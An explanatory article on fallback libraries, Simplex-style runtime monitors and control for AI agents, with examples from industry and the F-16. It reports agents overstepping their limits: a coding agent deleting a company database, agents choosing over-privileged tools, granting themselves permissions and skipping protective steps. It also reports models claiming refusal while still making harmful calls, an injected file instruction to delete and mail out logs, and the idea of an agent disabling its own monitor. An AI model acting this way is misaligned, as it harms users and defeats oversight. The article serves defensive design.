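# Libraries of pre-approved fallback behaviors for AI agents

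## What a fallback library is and what it is meant to prevent

A fallback library is a finite set of procedures that people have vetted in advance. When an AI agent's primary plan fails, the agent must choose from this set. The idea comes from control engineering, where a simple, trusted controller takes over when a complex one starts to fail. Developers now apply it to agents built on language models, which otherwise tend to respond to failure by trying something new.

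Suppose a shop's customer-service agent has to refund $80 for a returned kettle. It confirms that the kettle has arrived, but the payment tool returns an error. The agent could improvise, which means inventing an unvetted course of action at run time, such as sending the money from another account or editing the order to make a different refund route available. It could stop and leave the customer waiting. It could also offer store credit, which is on a short list of fallbacks that the shop approved months earlier.

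When the payment tool fails, an agent that improvises will often get the customer the money. But the tool may have failed just after the $80 moved, and an agent that guesses it failed before then will pay twice. Wrong guesses do more damage when the agent has more powerful tools. In an extreme case in April 2026, a coding agent wiped the database of the startup PocketOS in nine seconds (Mallett, 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*; Smith, 2026, *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*).

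An agent of this kind is a language model running in a loop. The model reads its instructions and the record of what has happened so far, then writes a tool call, which names a piece of software, such as a payment service or a database, and gives the inputs for it. Ordinary code runs the call and passes the result back to the model, which writes the next call. An error message is added to the record as ordinary text, and the model can follow it with any call the tools permit.

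The behavior that a fallback library is meant to prevent is often a call to a tool with more access than the task needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested agents on tasks where a tool with less access was enough but one with more access was also available. Mainstream agents commonly picked the tool with more access, and did so more often after a temporary failure.

### The parts of the design

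A library needs a trigger, which is a test for whether the primary plan has failed or is about to become unsafe. The trigger can be a simple counter. *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, suggests cutting off a tool when, for example, half its calls fail within 60 seconds or five in a row time out.

Counters like these detect only explicit failures. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) planted faults in the tools of six models over 1,920 trials and recorded whether the agent treated the result as a problem. Agents did so in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. Even the 58.8% overstates how well they detected faults, since they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no planted fault. Adding a line to the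 prompt asking the agent to check every result made no difference. The models tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, are well behind today's best, so the rates may have changed. Still, if the payment tool reports success after refunding $8 instead of $80, a trigger that depends on an error code won't fire, and no fallback will run, however good the library is.

Once the trigger fires, the agent needs something to choose from. Each entry in the library is one procedure, with the conditions under which the agent may use it and the end state it should reach. The shop's list might look like this:

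| Entry | Conditions | End state |
|---|---|---|
| Pay through the second payment company | The first company confirms that no money moved | One refund on record |
| Offer store credit | No money moved; the customer agrees; under $100 | Credit on the account, refund request closed |
| Queue for the nightly batch | The payment service is down for everyone | Refund pending, customer told the date |

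Much of a fallback's safety depends on the conditions for using it. For example, paying through a second company is fine if the first payment failed, but it means paying twice if the first one went through. Whoever vets the entry therefore has to vet the condition as well as the steps.

The selector, which picks an entry, can be a person, a fixed program or a model, including the same model whose plan has just failed. If two entries fit the kettle case, a program might always take the first on the list, while a model could read the customer's messages and infer that they would be unhappy with store credit. A model can use judgement, but it may also choose badly among the approved options.

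When no entry fits, the agent stops in an acceptable state and hands the task over to a human. For the refund, it leaves the order untouched and puts the case in someone's queue, with a note of which payment calls it has already made. Unlike merely stopping, this means somebody has the task and knows its status.

### Keeping the agent to the list

All of this could be written into the agent's instructions, but the agent might not reliably follow them. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tested agents in 544 scenarios and found that labelling each tool with its level of access reduced the choice of needlessly powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. In the strongest configuration, the share of scenarios that agents completed without touching a risky tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. That is a large gain from a few words of text,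 but nearly half the scenarios still had no safe completion. The paper recommends such labels as a lightweight addition to enforcement, not a replacement for it.

In *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, Samani and Atkeson (2026) use the term "latitude" for what enforcement limits, which is the set of options a model may choose from. Latitude is one of six ways they list in which a system can rely more or less on a language model. Others include how much weight to give the model's output and whether to check it first. For a model that plans, a designer narrows latitude by limiting the available actions or skills. For one that steers a robot, the designer might limit how far a single command can move the machine. In both cases, the system must be able to enforce the limits independently of the model.

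An older experiment that Samani and Atkeson recount shows why that independence matters. In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues had GPT-4 write plans for rearranging blocks and then judge them. It accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans. A conventional program that encoded the rules of the task could judge the same plans without relying on GPT-4. Current models would surely do better on blocks, but a check that runs outside the model stays reliable however often the model errs, provided its rules are right.

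The enforcer is usually a runtime monitor, a program that checks each proposed action and can block it before it runs. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes an agent as a policy that takes the user's instruction and the current state *s* and returns an action from a set *A*. After the trigger fires, a fallback library replaces *A* with a much smaller set *E(s)*, the entries whose conditions hold in state *s*. The selector picks from *E(s)*, the monitor blocks every other action, and if *E(s)* is empty, the agent hands over control.

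Governments have also begun to recommend giving agents little freedom. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's regulator for digital technology, advises organisations to write operating procedures that an agent must follow, on the grounds that more autonomy makes agents less predictable and so more prone to error. This is stricter than a fallback library, which leaves the agent free until something goes wrong.

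A system's latitude can also widen. When only performance is at stake, Samani and Atkeson suggest enlarging the permitted region after a run of successes and shrinking it after failures. This doesn't work for options that a designer has excluded for safety, because the system never observes the outcomes of choices it isn't allowed to make. Evidence about those options has to come from offline tests or a validated simulation. New entries in a fallback library therefore have to be vetted, and a long record of good behaviour on the old entries is no evidence about a new one.

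### Blocking, retrying and changing the model

A fallback library most closely resembles a filter that only blocks bad actions, but it also gives the agent something else to do. *AgentSpec* illustrates the difference with a small rule language in which each rule names a triggering event, a condition to check, and a response. Each rule is a specification, meaning a formal statement that a program can check against the agent's actions. The possible responses include stopping the action, asking the user, and running a predefined action. If a rule only stops the action, the agent still has all its other tools and may try a cleverer way to get the same result. A rule that runs a predefined action instead works like a fallback library with one entry.

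The difference affects both safety and output. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that agents carried on without a failed protective step in 41 of 249 runs. It also found that some models completed more tasks when blocking was combined with an offer of recovery than with blocking alone.

Retrying is different again, because it repeats the primary plan. AWS's *AGENTREL07-BP02 Enable automatic recovery from agent execution failures* tells developers to classify the failure first. A busy server may answer in a few seconds, so a retry makes sense, whereas a refused permission will fail the same way however often the agent asks. The test environment in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) builds in the same contrast: a timeout clears on half of all retries and a denied permission never does. The fallback library comes in when retries have run out or were pointless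 from the start. (With payments even the retry needs care, for the reason that the kettle customer might get $160.)

If the first model is unavailable, a second can take over the conversation with the same tools and the same freedom to improvise, so switching models does not restrict the agent. AWS distinguishes this from what it calls a fallback chain for tools, in which the agent tries an equivalent tool, then a reduced service, then a human. The chain resembles a fallback library whose selector always works down the list in order. AWS also advises telling users when they are getting the reduced service, because otherwise they will mistake a worse answer for a normal one. This advice applies to any fallback library.

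### What the list costs

Whether a library is worth having depends on its coverage and its capability loss. Coverage is the share of failures for which some entry applies and leads to an acceptable outcome; the remaining share is the coverage gap. Capability loss is the useful work that goes undone because the agent must follow the library instead of improvising.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Two agents each face 1,000 runs in which the primary plan has failed.

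| Agent | Finished | Damage | Unfinished, no damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to improvise | 850 | 10 | 140 |
| Bound to the library | 665 | 0 | 335 |

If every entry that applies also finishes the task, coverage is 66.5%. The agent with the library hands over the other 335 runs and finishes 850 − 665 = 185 fewer tasks than the improvising agent. If each finished task is worth 1 point and each damaging run loses *D* points, the improvising agent scores 850 − 10*D* and the agent with the library scores 665. The library is therefore better only if 10*D* is more than 185, meaning that one damaging run is worse than losing 18.5 finished tasks.

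A bar of 18.5 is high for the kettle, where damage means paying $80 twice, so the shop might reasonably let the agent improvise, but it is very low for an agent that can delete the order database. The shop could sensibly require its agent to use a library for some tools and let it improvise with others.

The break-even point of 18.5 is uncertain because damaging runs are rare, which makes their rate hard to estimate. If a developer observed 10 in 1,000 runs, the usual 95% interval for the true rate would be about 5 to 18 per 1,000, which puts the break-even point anywhere from roughly 10 to nearly 40.

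The calculation also assumes that handovers neither help nor hurt the shop. If each unfinished run goes to a person and sets the shop back by the equivalent of *h* finished tasks, the break-even point becomes 18.5 + 19.5*h*, because the library hands over 195 more runs than the improvising agent does. At half a task per handover, the break-even point is 28.25. But *h* can be negative. If the person issues the refund and the shop comes out half a task ahead each time, the break-even point drops to 8.75. The result therefore depends heavily on who receives the handovers and how long they take.

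The zero in the damage column also assumes that the selector never picks a harmful entry. If five of the library's 1,000 runs do damage, because someone wrote a condition too loosely or the model misread the situation, the break-even point doubles to 37. If ten do, the library no longer has a safety advantage and only reduces capability.

The example also leaves out false alarms, because it starts from runs that have already failed. A real trigger also fires on healthy runs. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) gives a rule for when to intervene. Let *p* be the share of runs that would fail if left alone, *r* the share of those that an intervention rescues, and *d* the share of healthy runs that it derails. Intervening rescues *pr* of all runs and derails (1 − *p*)*d*, so it helps overall only when *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*).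 With a rescue rate of 30% and a derailment rate of 10%, more than a quarter of runs must be heading for failure. The rule counts only finished tasks, so a trigger that also prevents damage can be worth using at a lower failure rate.

The example understates the case for a library because it assumes that an agent without a list knows what to do, and many don't. In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) broke the tools of seven models across ten sets of tasks, most of them in customer service, and performance fell in 69 of the 70 combinations. They then gave a small model a map of alternative tools, rules for when to retry or escalate, and running statistics on which failures had proved recoverable. Its completion rate under tool failures rose from 20.1% to 36.9%, so a good list may make a model like that more capable on balance. A model twice the size gained much less, going from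 33.3% to 39.3%, as one would expect if stronger models already work out most of the alternatives for themselves. Both models were free to ignore the map, so the experiment measured how much a list helps as information, but not how much capability an agent loses when everything else is forbidden.

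## The Simplex architecture: a simple controller backs up a complex one

The Simplex architecture is a fallback library with a single entry. A complex program runs a machine as long as a simpler, trusted program could still keep the machine safe. The simple program takes over just before it would lose that ability. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) sets out the design for factories and other industrial plants.

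They wanted to make upgrades safe. Their paper *Evolving dependable real-time systems* explains that builders of control systems had started to buy commercial components to save money. Vendors then kept releasing new versions, some of which were bound to contain bugs. With Simplex, engineers could install a new, untrusted controller while the plant was running, because a trusted one was ready to take over. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to a machine that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing.

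### Why a simple backup

Sha made the general argument in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. One common way to make software more reliable is to have several teams write the same program and let the versions vote. But each team then gets only part of the budget. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides based on Sha's own, starts from three postulates: complexity breeds bugs, the last few bugs are much harder to find than the first, and all budgets are finite. The slides then propose a formula that fits the first two:

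*R* = e^(−*kCt*/*E*)

Here *R* is the probability that a program runs for a time *t* without failing, *C* is its complexity, *E* is the effort spent on it and *k* is a constant. Doubling the complexity or halving the effort doubles the failure rate.

As an invented example, suppose that *kCt*/*E* is 0.1 when the whole budget goes into one complex program. That program fails 9.5% of the time. If three teams share the budget, each version fails 26% of the time and a majority fails 16.7% of the time, so voting is less reliable than the single program. If half the budget goes into the complex program and half into a backup with a tenth of its complexity, the backup fails only 2.0% of the time.

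| Budget | One complex program fails | Majority of three fails | Simple backup fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.5% | 16.7% | 2.0% |
| Ten times larger | 1.0% | 0.26% | 0.20% |

Whether diversity improves reliability depends on the starting point, as the second row shows, though the slides conclude that it does not. The vote is more reliable than a single version once that version would fail less than about 4.5% of the time. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's set of slides on the 2001 paper, states Sha's conclusion more carefully: dividing the budget can raise or lower reliability, and a simple, reliable core that handles the critical functions matters most.

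The table also favors voting in two ways. It assumes that the three versions fail independently, although teams that work from the same requirements tend to make the same mistakes. It also counts every failure of the simple backup as a failure of the whole system, as if the complex program never worked. If those two programs fail independently too, they fail together only 0.36% of the time on the original budget and 0.004% on the larger one. This calculation leaves out the logic that switches between them, which must also be right.

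A backup can be this simple because safety usually requires less than good performance does. The slides give the example of power steering, where the driver must be able to steer even when the power fails. A mechanical linkage can ensure this, and the powered system only makes steering easier.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha illustrates the design with sorting. An engineer has a slow sorting program that she has proved correct and a fast one that nobody can verify. A small trusted program lets the fast one rearrange the list but not add, remove or alter any item. The trusted program then checks that the result is in order. If the check fails, or if the fast program exceeds a time limit, the slow program sorts the list. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha points out that this would hold even if a human did the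 fast sorting.

A controller's output is harder to check than a sorted list, since there is often no quick way to tell whether a steering command is correct. Simplex instead checks whether the backup could still recover after the command has run, which is easier. If the backup might not recover, Simplex rejects the command. Otherwise, it allows the command without verifying that it is correct.

Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is complex software, written for that aircraft and optimised for a wide range of conditions. The secondary controller uses control laws that Boeing originally developed for the 747 and that had been in service for more than 25 years. The 777 should fly only where the secondary controller could keep it stable, or the backup would be of no use. The evidence that the backup is reliable is its service record, which covers only the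 conditions in which 747s have flown.

### The switching rule

A Simplex system has an advanced controller, which is capable but unverified, and a baseline controller, which is simple and trusted. Switching logic chooses between them. It acts as the trigger, and since the baseline controller is the only fallback, there is nothing for a selector to do. (Some robots have several recovery plans, each safe from a different set of states, and do need one.)

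The rule depends on the recoverable region, the set of states from which the baseline controller can still keep the system safe. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) requires that the region contain no unsafe state and that a system starting inside it stay inside while the baseline controller runs. In symbols, whenever *s* is in the region *R*, so is *f*(*s*, *β*(*s*)), where *β*(*s*) is the baseline controller's command in state *s* and *f*(*s*, *a*) is the state that follows when command *a* runs in state *s*.

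Control software works in fixed periods, often a fraction of a second long. In each one:

1. Sensors report the current state *s*.
2. The advanced controller proposes a command *a*.
3. The switching logic predicts the next state, *f*(*s*, *a*).
4. If the next state is in *R*, the command runs. If not, the baseline controller's command runs instead.

The advanced controller's commands run only when they keep the system in *R*, and the baseline controller's commands always keep it there, so a system that starts in *R* never leaves it. This proof uses no facts about the advanced controller, so the guarantee holds even if that controller is badly written or hostile.

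If a car is heading for a wall at 20 m/s and its baseline controller simply brakes at 5 m/s², its stopping distance is *v*²/(2*a*) = 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m. At that speed, the recoverable region is every position more than 40 m from the wall.

Switching at 40 m would be too late, however. Suppose the software checks every 0.1 s and finds the car 40.1 m away, just inside the region. The advanced controller stays in control for one more period and accelerates at 3 m/s². By the next check, the car has covered about 2.0 m and is doing 20.3 m/s. It now needs 41.2 m to stop but has only 38.1 m. The baseline controller brakes as hard as it can, but the car still hits the wall at about 5.6 m/s.

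The switch has to come one period earlier, while there is still room for the worst thing the advanced controller could do in that period:

| | Distance |
|---|---|
| Covered in 0.1 s while accelerating | 2.015 m |
| Needed to stop from 20.3 m/s | 41.209 m |
| Total | 43.224 m |

So the baseline controller must take over at about 43.2 m. The extra 3.2 m is lost capability, because a perfect advanced controller could have used that stretch of road safely. The loss grows quickly as the time between checks increases. With checks every half second, the baseline controller would have to take over at 56.6 m.

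Phan and colleagues list three ways to build in this margin. An engineer can shrink the region by the most the state could change in one period, which gives the 43.2 m. The switching logic can instead simulate the command the advanced controller has proposed. This requires less distance, since 42 m is enough if the command is to coast and 40 m is enough if it is to brake fully. When the outcome of a command is uncertain, the logic can compute every state the system might reach within the period and require all of them to be in the region. The F-16 has a system in this family that takes over from the pilot to avoid crashing into the ground.

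### Finding the recoverable region

For a car and a wall, the region follows from one line of algebra. For more complicated machines, engineers often use a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number, *V*(*s*), that works rather like energy. *V* never rises while the baseline controller runs, so a system that starts in the region where *V*(*s*) ≤ *c*, for some level *c*, stays there. The engineer picks the largest *c* for which this region contains no unsafe state.

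The method can exclude recoverable states. The region is usually an ellipse, or its equivalent in more dimensions, while the safety limits form a box, such as a maximum angle and a maximum speed. An ellipse can fill at most 79% of a rectangle, and some of the excluded corners may be safe. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) object that existing methods for designing backup controllers are not meant to maximize the region's size and do not set a deadline for correcting a dangerous course.

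The other main method is reachability analysis, which computes every state that the system can reach under the baseline controller. The computation starts from a small set of states and adds whatever can follow from them until nothing new appears. If the finished set contains no unsafe state, it is a recoverable region. The exact set usually can't be computed, so practical tools overestimate it. Overestimating is safe, but the larger set may include unsafe states that the system would never enter, and then the proof fails even though the baseline controller works. The safety guarantee depends on verifying the baseline controller, but Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) point out in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* that many papers skip this work and assume that a verified controller already exists.

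Their own method starts with a small proven region and enlarges it while the system runs. In their example, a quantity *x* must stay between −3 and 8, and the advanced controller tries to keep it as high as possible. The initial proof covers only −1 to 2. When the advanced controller tries to raise *x* to 4, the software checks whether the baseline controller could recover from there. It could, so the software extends the region to 4. At 6 the check fails because the baseline controller would let *x* keep rising past 8. The software then searches for a repair, finds that two "down" commands in a row lead back into the proven region, and adds them to the baseline controller. A second repair extends the region to 8.

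The proven region has grown from 3 units wide to 9, out of a permitted 11, so the baseline controller takes over much less often. The guarantee still holds, because a state joins the region only after a proof. If the computer can't finish the proof within a control period, the baseline controller takes over temporarily and the proof can run later. A shop could treat its agent's fallback library the same way and consider each unnecessary fallback for review.

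### Later versions

In the original design, the baseline controller, once it took over, kept control until someone manually re-enabled the advanced one. That suits a faulty upgrade but is excessive for a single bad command. Phan and colleagues made the return of control automatic. In their main experiment, a neural network steers a small simulated rover around obstacles. At full speed, the baseline controller takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 m. It stops the rover, turns it to a safe heading and moves off, then gives control back only when nothing is within 0.81 m. The gap between the two distances prevents control from switching rapidly back and forth.

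While the baseline controller drives, the software retrains the network, with a large penalty for the kind of command that caused the switch. Across 10,000 runs, the baseline controller took over 456 times, which produced about 71,000 training updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network on its own from 1,000 starting points. It gave an unrecoverable command in 100 runs before the retraining and in 8 afterwards. It also reached its target in 970 runs, up from 865. Eight failures in 1,000 is still far too many for a rover without a backup, so the retraining reduced the loss of capability, but the rover still needed the baseline controller.

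They also found that the training signal matters a great deal. In a separate experiment on balancing a pendulum, they replaced each bad command during training with a safe one and let the network learn only from the replacement. The resulting networks gave an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while networks penalized for their own bad commands never did. This suggests that a filter that corrects a learning system without penalizing it can leave the system just as dangerous once the filter is removed.

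Verifying the baseline controller is often the hardest part of building a Simplex system. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, 2021) showed how to do without that verification. In its Black-Box Simplex design, the baseline controller receives the advanced controller's proposed command and tries to produce a plan that begins with that command and ends in a state that is easy to keep safe, such as parked at the side of the road. The switching logic checks whether the plan is safe. If it is, the logic stores the plan and lets the advanced controller's command run. If the baseline controller can't produce a safe plan, the system carries out the rest of the plan it stored one step earlier.

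Neither controller has to be correct, because a checked plan is always in reserve. In simulation, the method kept 12 robots from colliding as they crossed a circle, and kept 15 F-16s at least 1,500 feet apart with an unverified neural network as the baseline controller. The method amounts to a fallback library with one entry, which changes every period and is vetted just before use instead of months ahead. The checker therefore has to be both correct and fast, which Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge is not easy either.

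All of these versions depend on the machine behaving as its model predicts. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 50 m to stop. If the baseline controller takes over 43.2 m from the wall, the car will hit the wall at about 7.4 m/s, even though all the software worked as designed. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) covers physical faults that change how a machine behaves, such as wheel damage that increases friction. A monitor estimates how far the machine has departed from its model, and the baseline controller takes over if the estimate passes a threshold, even when the state looks safe. The baseline controller also tolerates such changes up to a known limit. *RSimplex* still depends on working sensors and actuators, so it offers no protection if the brakes fail completely.

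### Applying Simplex to language-model agents

Engineers still build on Simplex. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for machines that contain neural networks, makes it the foundation for run-time safety. Simplex also looks well suited to tool-using agents, because its proof never relies on the advanced controller, which in an agent would be a language model that nobody can verify. But Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, call the transfer "non-trivial" and consider how to do it an open question. Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, a framework for judging the actions that language models propose in industrial plants, borrow Simplex's separation between proposing and checking but state that their framework does not inherit its formal guarantees.

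The proof relies on a model of the system, knowledge of its current state, and a fallback that can always run, and these are hard to provide. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) is the most complete attempt to provide all three for a tool-using agent. It describes the agent's state by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent can write files and whether someone has confirmed the change. The agent's actions are types of tool call, one of which, HALT, ends the task and hands control to a human. A filter lists the calls that the agent may make in each state, and always includes HALT.

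In place of a recoverable region, they compute a bound on the probability of harm. Let *V*ₖ(*s*) be the highest chance of reaching a harmful state within *k* more calls from state *s*. It is 1 if harm has already happened and 0 after HALT. Otherwise

*V*ₖ(*s*) = max over *a* and *q* of Σ *q*(*s*′) *V*ₖ₋₁(*s*′)

where *a* ranges over the permitted calls and *q* over all the outcome probabilities that the agent's past logs can't rule out. If the bound is too high, the software removes permissions one at a time until it is low enough. Like the Simplex proof, the result holds for every controller behind the filter, which means that a company can replace its language model without repeating the analysis.

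Baheri and Wei tested this in a simulated file system where the agent had to change a production file, but only after getting confirmation. They built the filter from 4,000 logged runs by a well-behaved scripted agent, so the logs contained no harmful sequences. The filter treats any call that the logs don't show in a given state as possibly dangerous, and it forbade about 4 of the 96 combinations of state and call. A version without this precaution forbade nothing and certified zero risk, yet an adversarial controller caused harm every time under it.

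They then put the scripted agent and three small open-weight language models behind the filter, with two settings for each model. In 30% of runs, on average, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. None of the 1,050 runs with the filter ended in harm, compared with as many as 84.7% of runs in some configurations without it.

| Controller | Harm without filter | Harm with filter | Success without filter | Success with filter |
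|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

The filter did not reduce capability here, and the 3-billion-parameter model did much better with it than without it. That model tended to give itself extra permissions before asking for confirmation. When the filter blocked the call and the software prompted the model again, it requested the confirmation it had skipped. These models are tiny by current standards, so their success rates are limited evidence about today's agents. The zeros are more robust, because the guarantee covers any controller and the filter also stopped the adversary. But they depend on the guarantee's assumptions, which are much easier to satisfy in a small sandbox than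 in a company's real systems.

### A model of the system

The formula for stopping distance holds for any car with the same brakes, but no such formula predicts what a tool call will do. One alternative is to write the model by hand. *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (2026) presents a safety layer for agents that manage computer systems, which requires operators to first write a trusted symbolic model of the system. According to the paper, operators with such a model don't need a language model for small, fully structured incidents, because an ordinary program is faster, cheaper and more reliable. The language model is useful as a selector that decides where to look, which diagnostic checks to request and which of several safe remedies best fits the operators' intent.

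In domains that already have a good simulator, a language model's commands can be checked much as Simplex does, by simulating each one a single step ahead. *SiLR* (2026) takes this approach and reports that earlier shields needed a fixed set of actions and either a backup policy or a model of the system's dynamics. A fixed set of actions is awkward for a coding agent, because "run this shell command" is formally one action but covers almost anything a computer can do.

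Baheri and Wei learn the probabilities from logs, but an engineer still has to list every possible outcome of each call, and the guarantee fails if one is missing. The yes-or-no facts must also capture everything in the agent's history that affects what happens next. If the outcome probabilities can vary by up to *η* depending on history that the facts leave out, the bound on harm over *T* calls rises by up to *Tη*/2. For ten calls, an *η* of 0.01 can add five percentage points, the entire risk budget in the file-system experiment.

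Statistical tests can't easily rule out an error that small. Baheri and Wei's test did detect a problem when they removed the fact recording confirmation. But with the full set of facts, chance alone could produce apparent differences of around 0.2, twenty times the size that would use up the budget. They write that the test can refute a set of facts but "never certify one".

### A known state

The car's switching logic reads distance from a sensor, but an agent relies mostly on text returned by its tools, and that text can be wrong or incomplete. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) points out that most agent software is written as if a call either succeeds or fails. This is how the kettle refund could go out twice. The paper proposes a wrapper that checks whether the intended effect has occurred before retrying.

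The language model's own account of events is no substitute for such a check. Yu and colleagues asked seven models to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Four refused in words but made tool calls anyway. On a harmless task, one model calculated the right average, then kept recalculating it until it ran out of turns. This was a small pilot with models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, mostly with a single run per model and task, so the rates mean little for current systems. But it does show why a trigger shouldn't depend on what the model writes about its intentions or progress.

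*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) describes a safety check that doesn't use the model's account of events. The software updates its record of the world only from physical measurements, and it allows an irreversible action only when that record shows that every precondition is met. The paper proves that no planner can then trigger an irreversible action on a false premise, however many false beliefs or false reports of completion it produces. A reversible action may still go ahead on a false premise and waste some time. The shop's equivalent of a measurement would be a query to the payment company's ledger.

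But the proof assumes that the measurements are correct, and a software tool can return a wrong value that looks plausible. Agents often missed such values in Kraishan's experiment. Independent measurements help only if they don't come from the faulty tool.

Uncertainty about the state can itself trigger the fallback. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes a laboratory where small computer-controlled cars kept colliding because a camera system misjudged their positions. In Crenshaw's Simplex design, the camera system reported a confidence level for each position, and the cars stopped when that level was too low. Similarly, when a payment times out, an agent could put the refund on hold until someone knows where the money is.

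### A fallback that can always run

Baheri and Wei assume that HALT is safe from every state in which harm hasn't yet happened. This is often reasonable for a file system. Software has an advantage over cars here because a stopped agent has no momentum, so it needs no equivalent of the 40 m. The filter only has to act before the irreversible call.

In other tasks, stopping doesn't immediately end the danger. Phan and colleagues also tested an artificial pancreas, whose baseline controller turns off the insulin pump. This can't remove insulin the patient has already received, so the system has to switch to the baseline controller before an excessive dose is delivered. Similarly, an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave customers locked out until someone finishes the job. *ADMITBench* gives the example of a chemical reactor that generates its own heat and has lost its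 cooling, which may cross a safety limit before help arrives. Misra and colleagues count holding, verifying and escalating as valid actions when evidence is poor or the model lacks authority, but whether such an action is safe depends on how long the plant can go without correction.

A fallback may also be unavailable because it depends on the same thing as the plan that failed. If an outage takes down both the payment service and the store-credit system, the shop's agent can't use one in place of the other. One property that Sha says engineers must verify is protection, which means that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component. A car's advanced controller can't cut the brake lines, but a coding agent with administrator access may well be able to delete the backup that its restore procedure needs, or change the settings of the monitor that is supposed to stop it.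 The agent's ordinary permissions therefore have to exclude everything the fallback needs to run.

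## Automatic ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is software that takes control of a fighter jet that is about to fly into the ground. It follows the Simplex design, with a human pilot as the advanced controller and an autopilot that performs a single manoeuvre as the baseline controller. NASA, the US Air Force and Lockheed Martin spent nearly three decades developing it for the F-16, whose pilots can black out in hard turns or lose track of which way is up.

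In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at almost nine times the force of gravity. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) recounts that the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the jet upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* (Thuloweit) reports that the student woke up and started to pull up, but the software had already begun the recovery.

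### Predicting the recovery

The height an F-16 needs to pull out of a dive depends on its speed, angle, bank, weight and thrust, and on the terrain ahead, so computing the whole recoverable region in advance would be very hard. Auto GCAS instead keeps asking whether a recovery that started now would work. Skoog, in *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*, a NASA briefing on the test program, breaks this into steps:

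1. Sensors report the jet's position and motion.
2. The software predicts the path of a recovery, including a short delay, the roll and pull, and the climb that follows.
3. It scans a stored elevation map around the jet's path and keeps the highest point in each band of distance, which reduces the landscape to a two-dimensional profile.
4. If the predicted path, with a safety buffer, touches the profile, the autopilot takes over. Otherwise the pilot keeps control.

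The third step errs on the side of caution, because a peak off to one side counts as if it were straight ahead.

Simulating one path takes far less computing than mapping every safe state. Hobbs and colleagues note that it also copes better with changing surroundings, but that longer predictions are more sensitive to errors. The method suits a fighter, which can pull out of a dive quickly and so needs only a short prediction. Once the autopilot takes over, it keeps control until the jet is on a course that clears the terrain, then returns control to the pilot.

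### One manoeuvre or several

The autopilot always rolls the wings level and then pulls up at about 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. One manoeuvre is enough because the ground is always below and an F-16 can climb steeply enough to clear most terrain if it starts in time. Hobbs and colleagues give several reasons for using a fixed manoeuvre, although a custom path for each dive might save some altitude. Engineers can verify the fixed manoeuvre beforehand, it needs little computing power, and pilots recognize it from their training, which helped them accept the system.

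Less powerful aircraft can't always climb over a ridge, so they may have to turn. NASA therefore developed versions that predict several escape paths. Unmanned Systems Technology's *NASA Successfully Test Auto GCAS on Small UAVs* (2012) describes a small drone avoiding a ridgeline with a hard right climbing turn. According to Tech Briefs, similar systems have worked on an F-16 and a Cirrus SR22, a single-engine private plane.

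A common method is to wait until only one path still works and take it just before it stops working. Suppose a drone approaching a ridge can escape by climbing straight ahead if it starts within 2 seconds, to the left within 4, or to the right within 7. If the software had only the straight climb, it would have to take over at 2 seconds, but with all three it can wait until 7 and then climb to the right.

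In general, if manoeuvre *i* stops working after *t*ᵢ seconds, the software takes over at the largest *t*ᵢ. Adding a manoeuvre to the list can only delay the takeover or leave it unchanged, so a longer list interferes less with whoever is flying. The disadvantage is that the other manoeuvres no longer work by the time the software acts, so it has no alternative if the remaining one, such as a right turn, fails.

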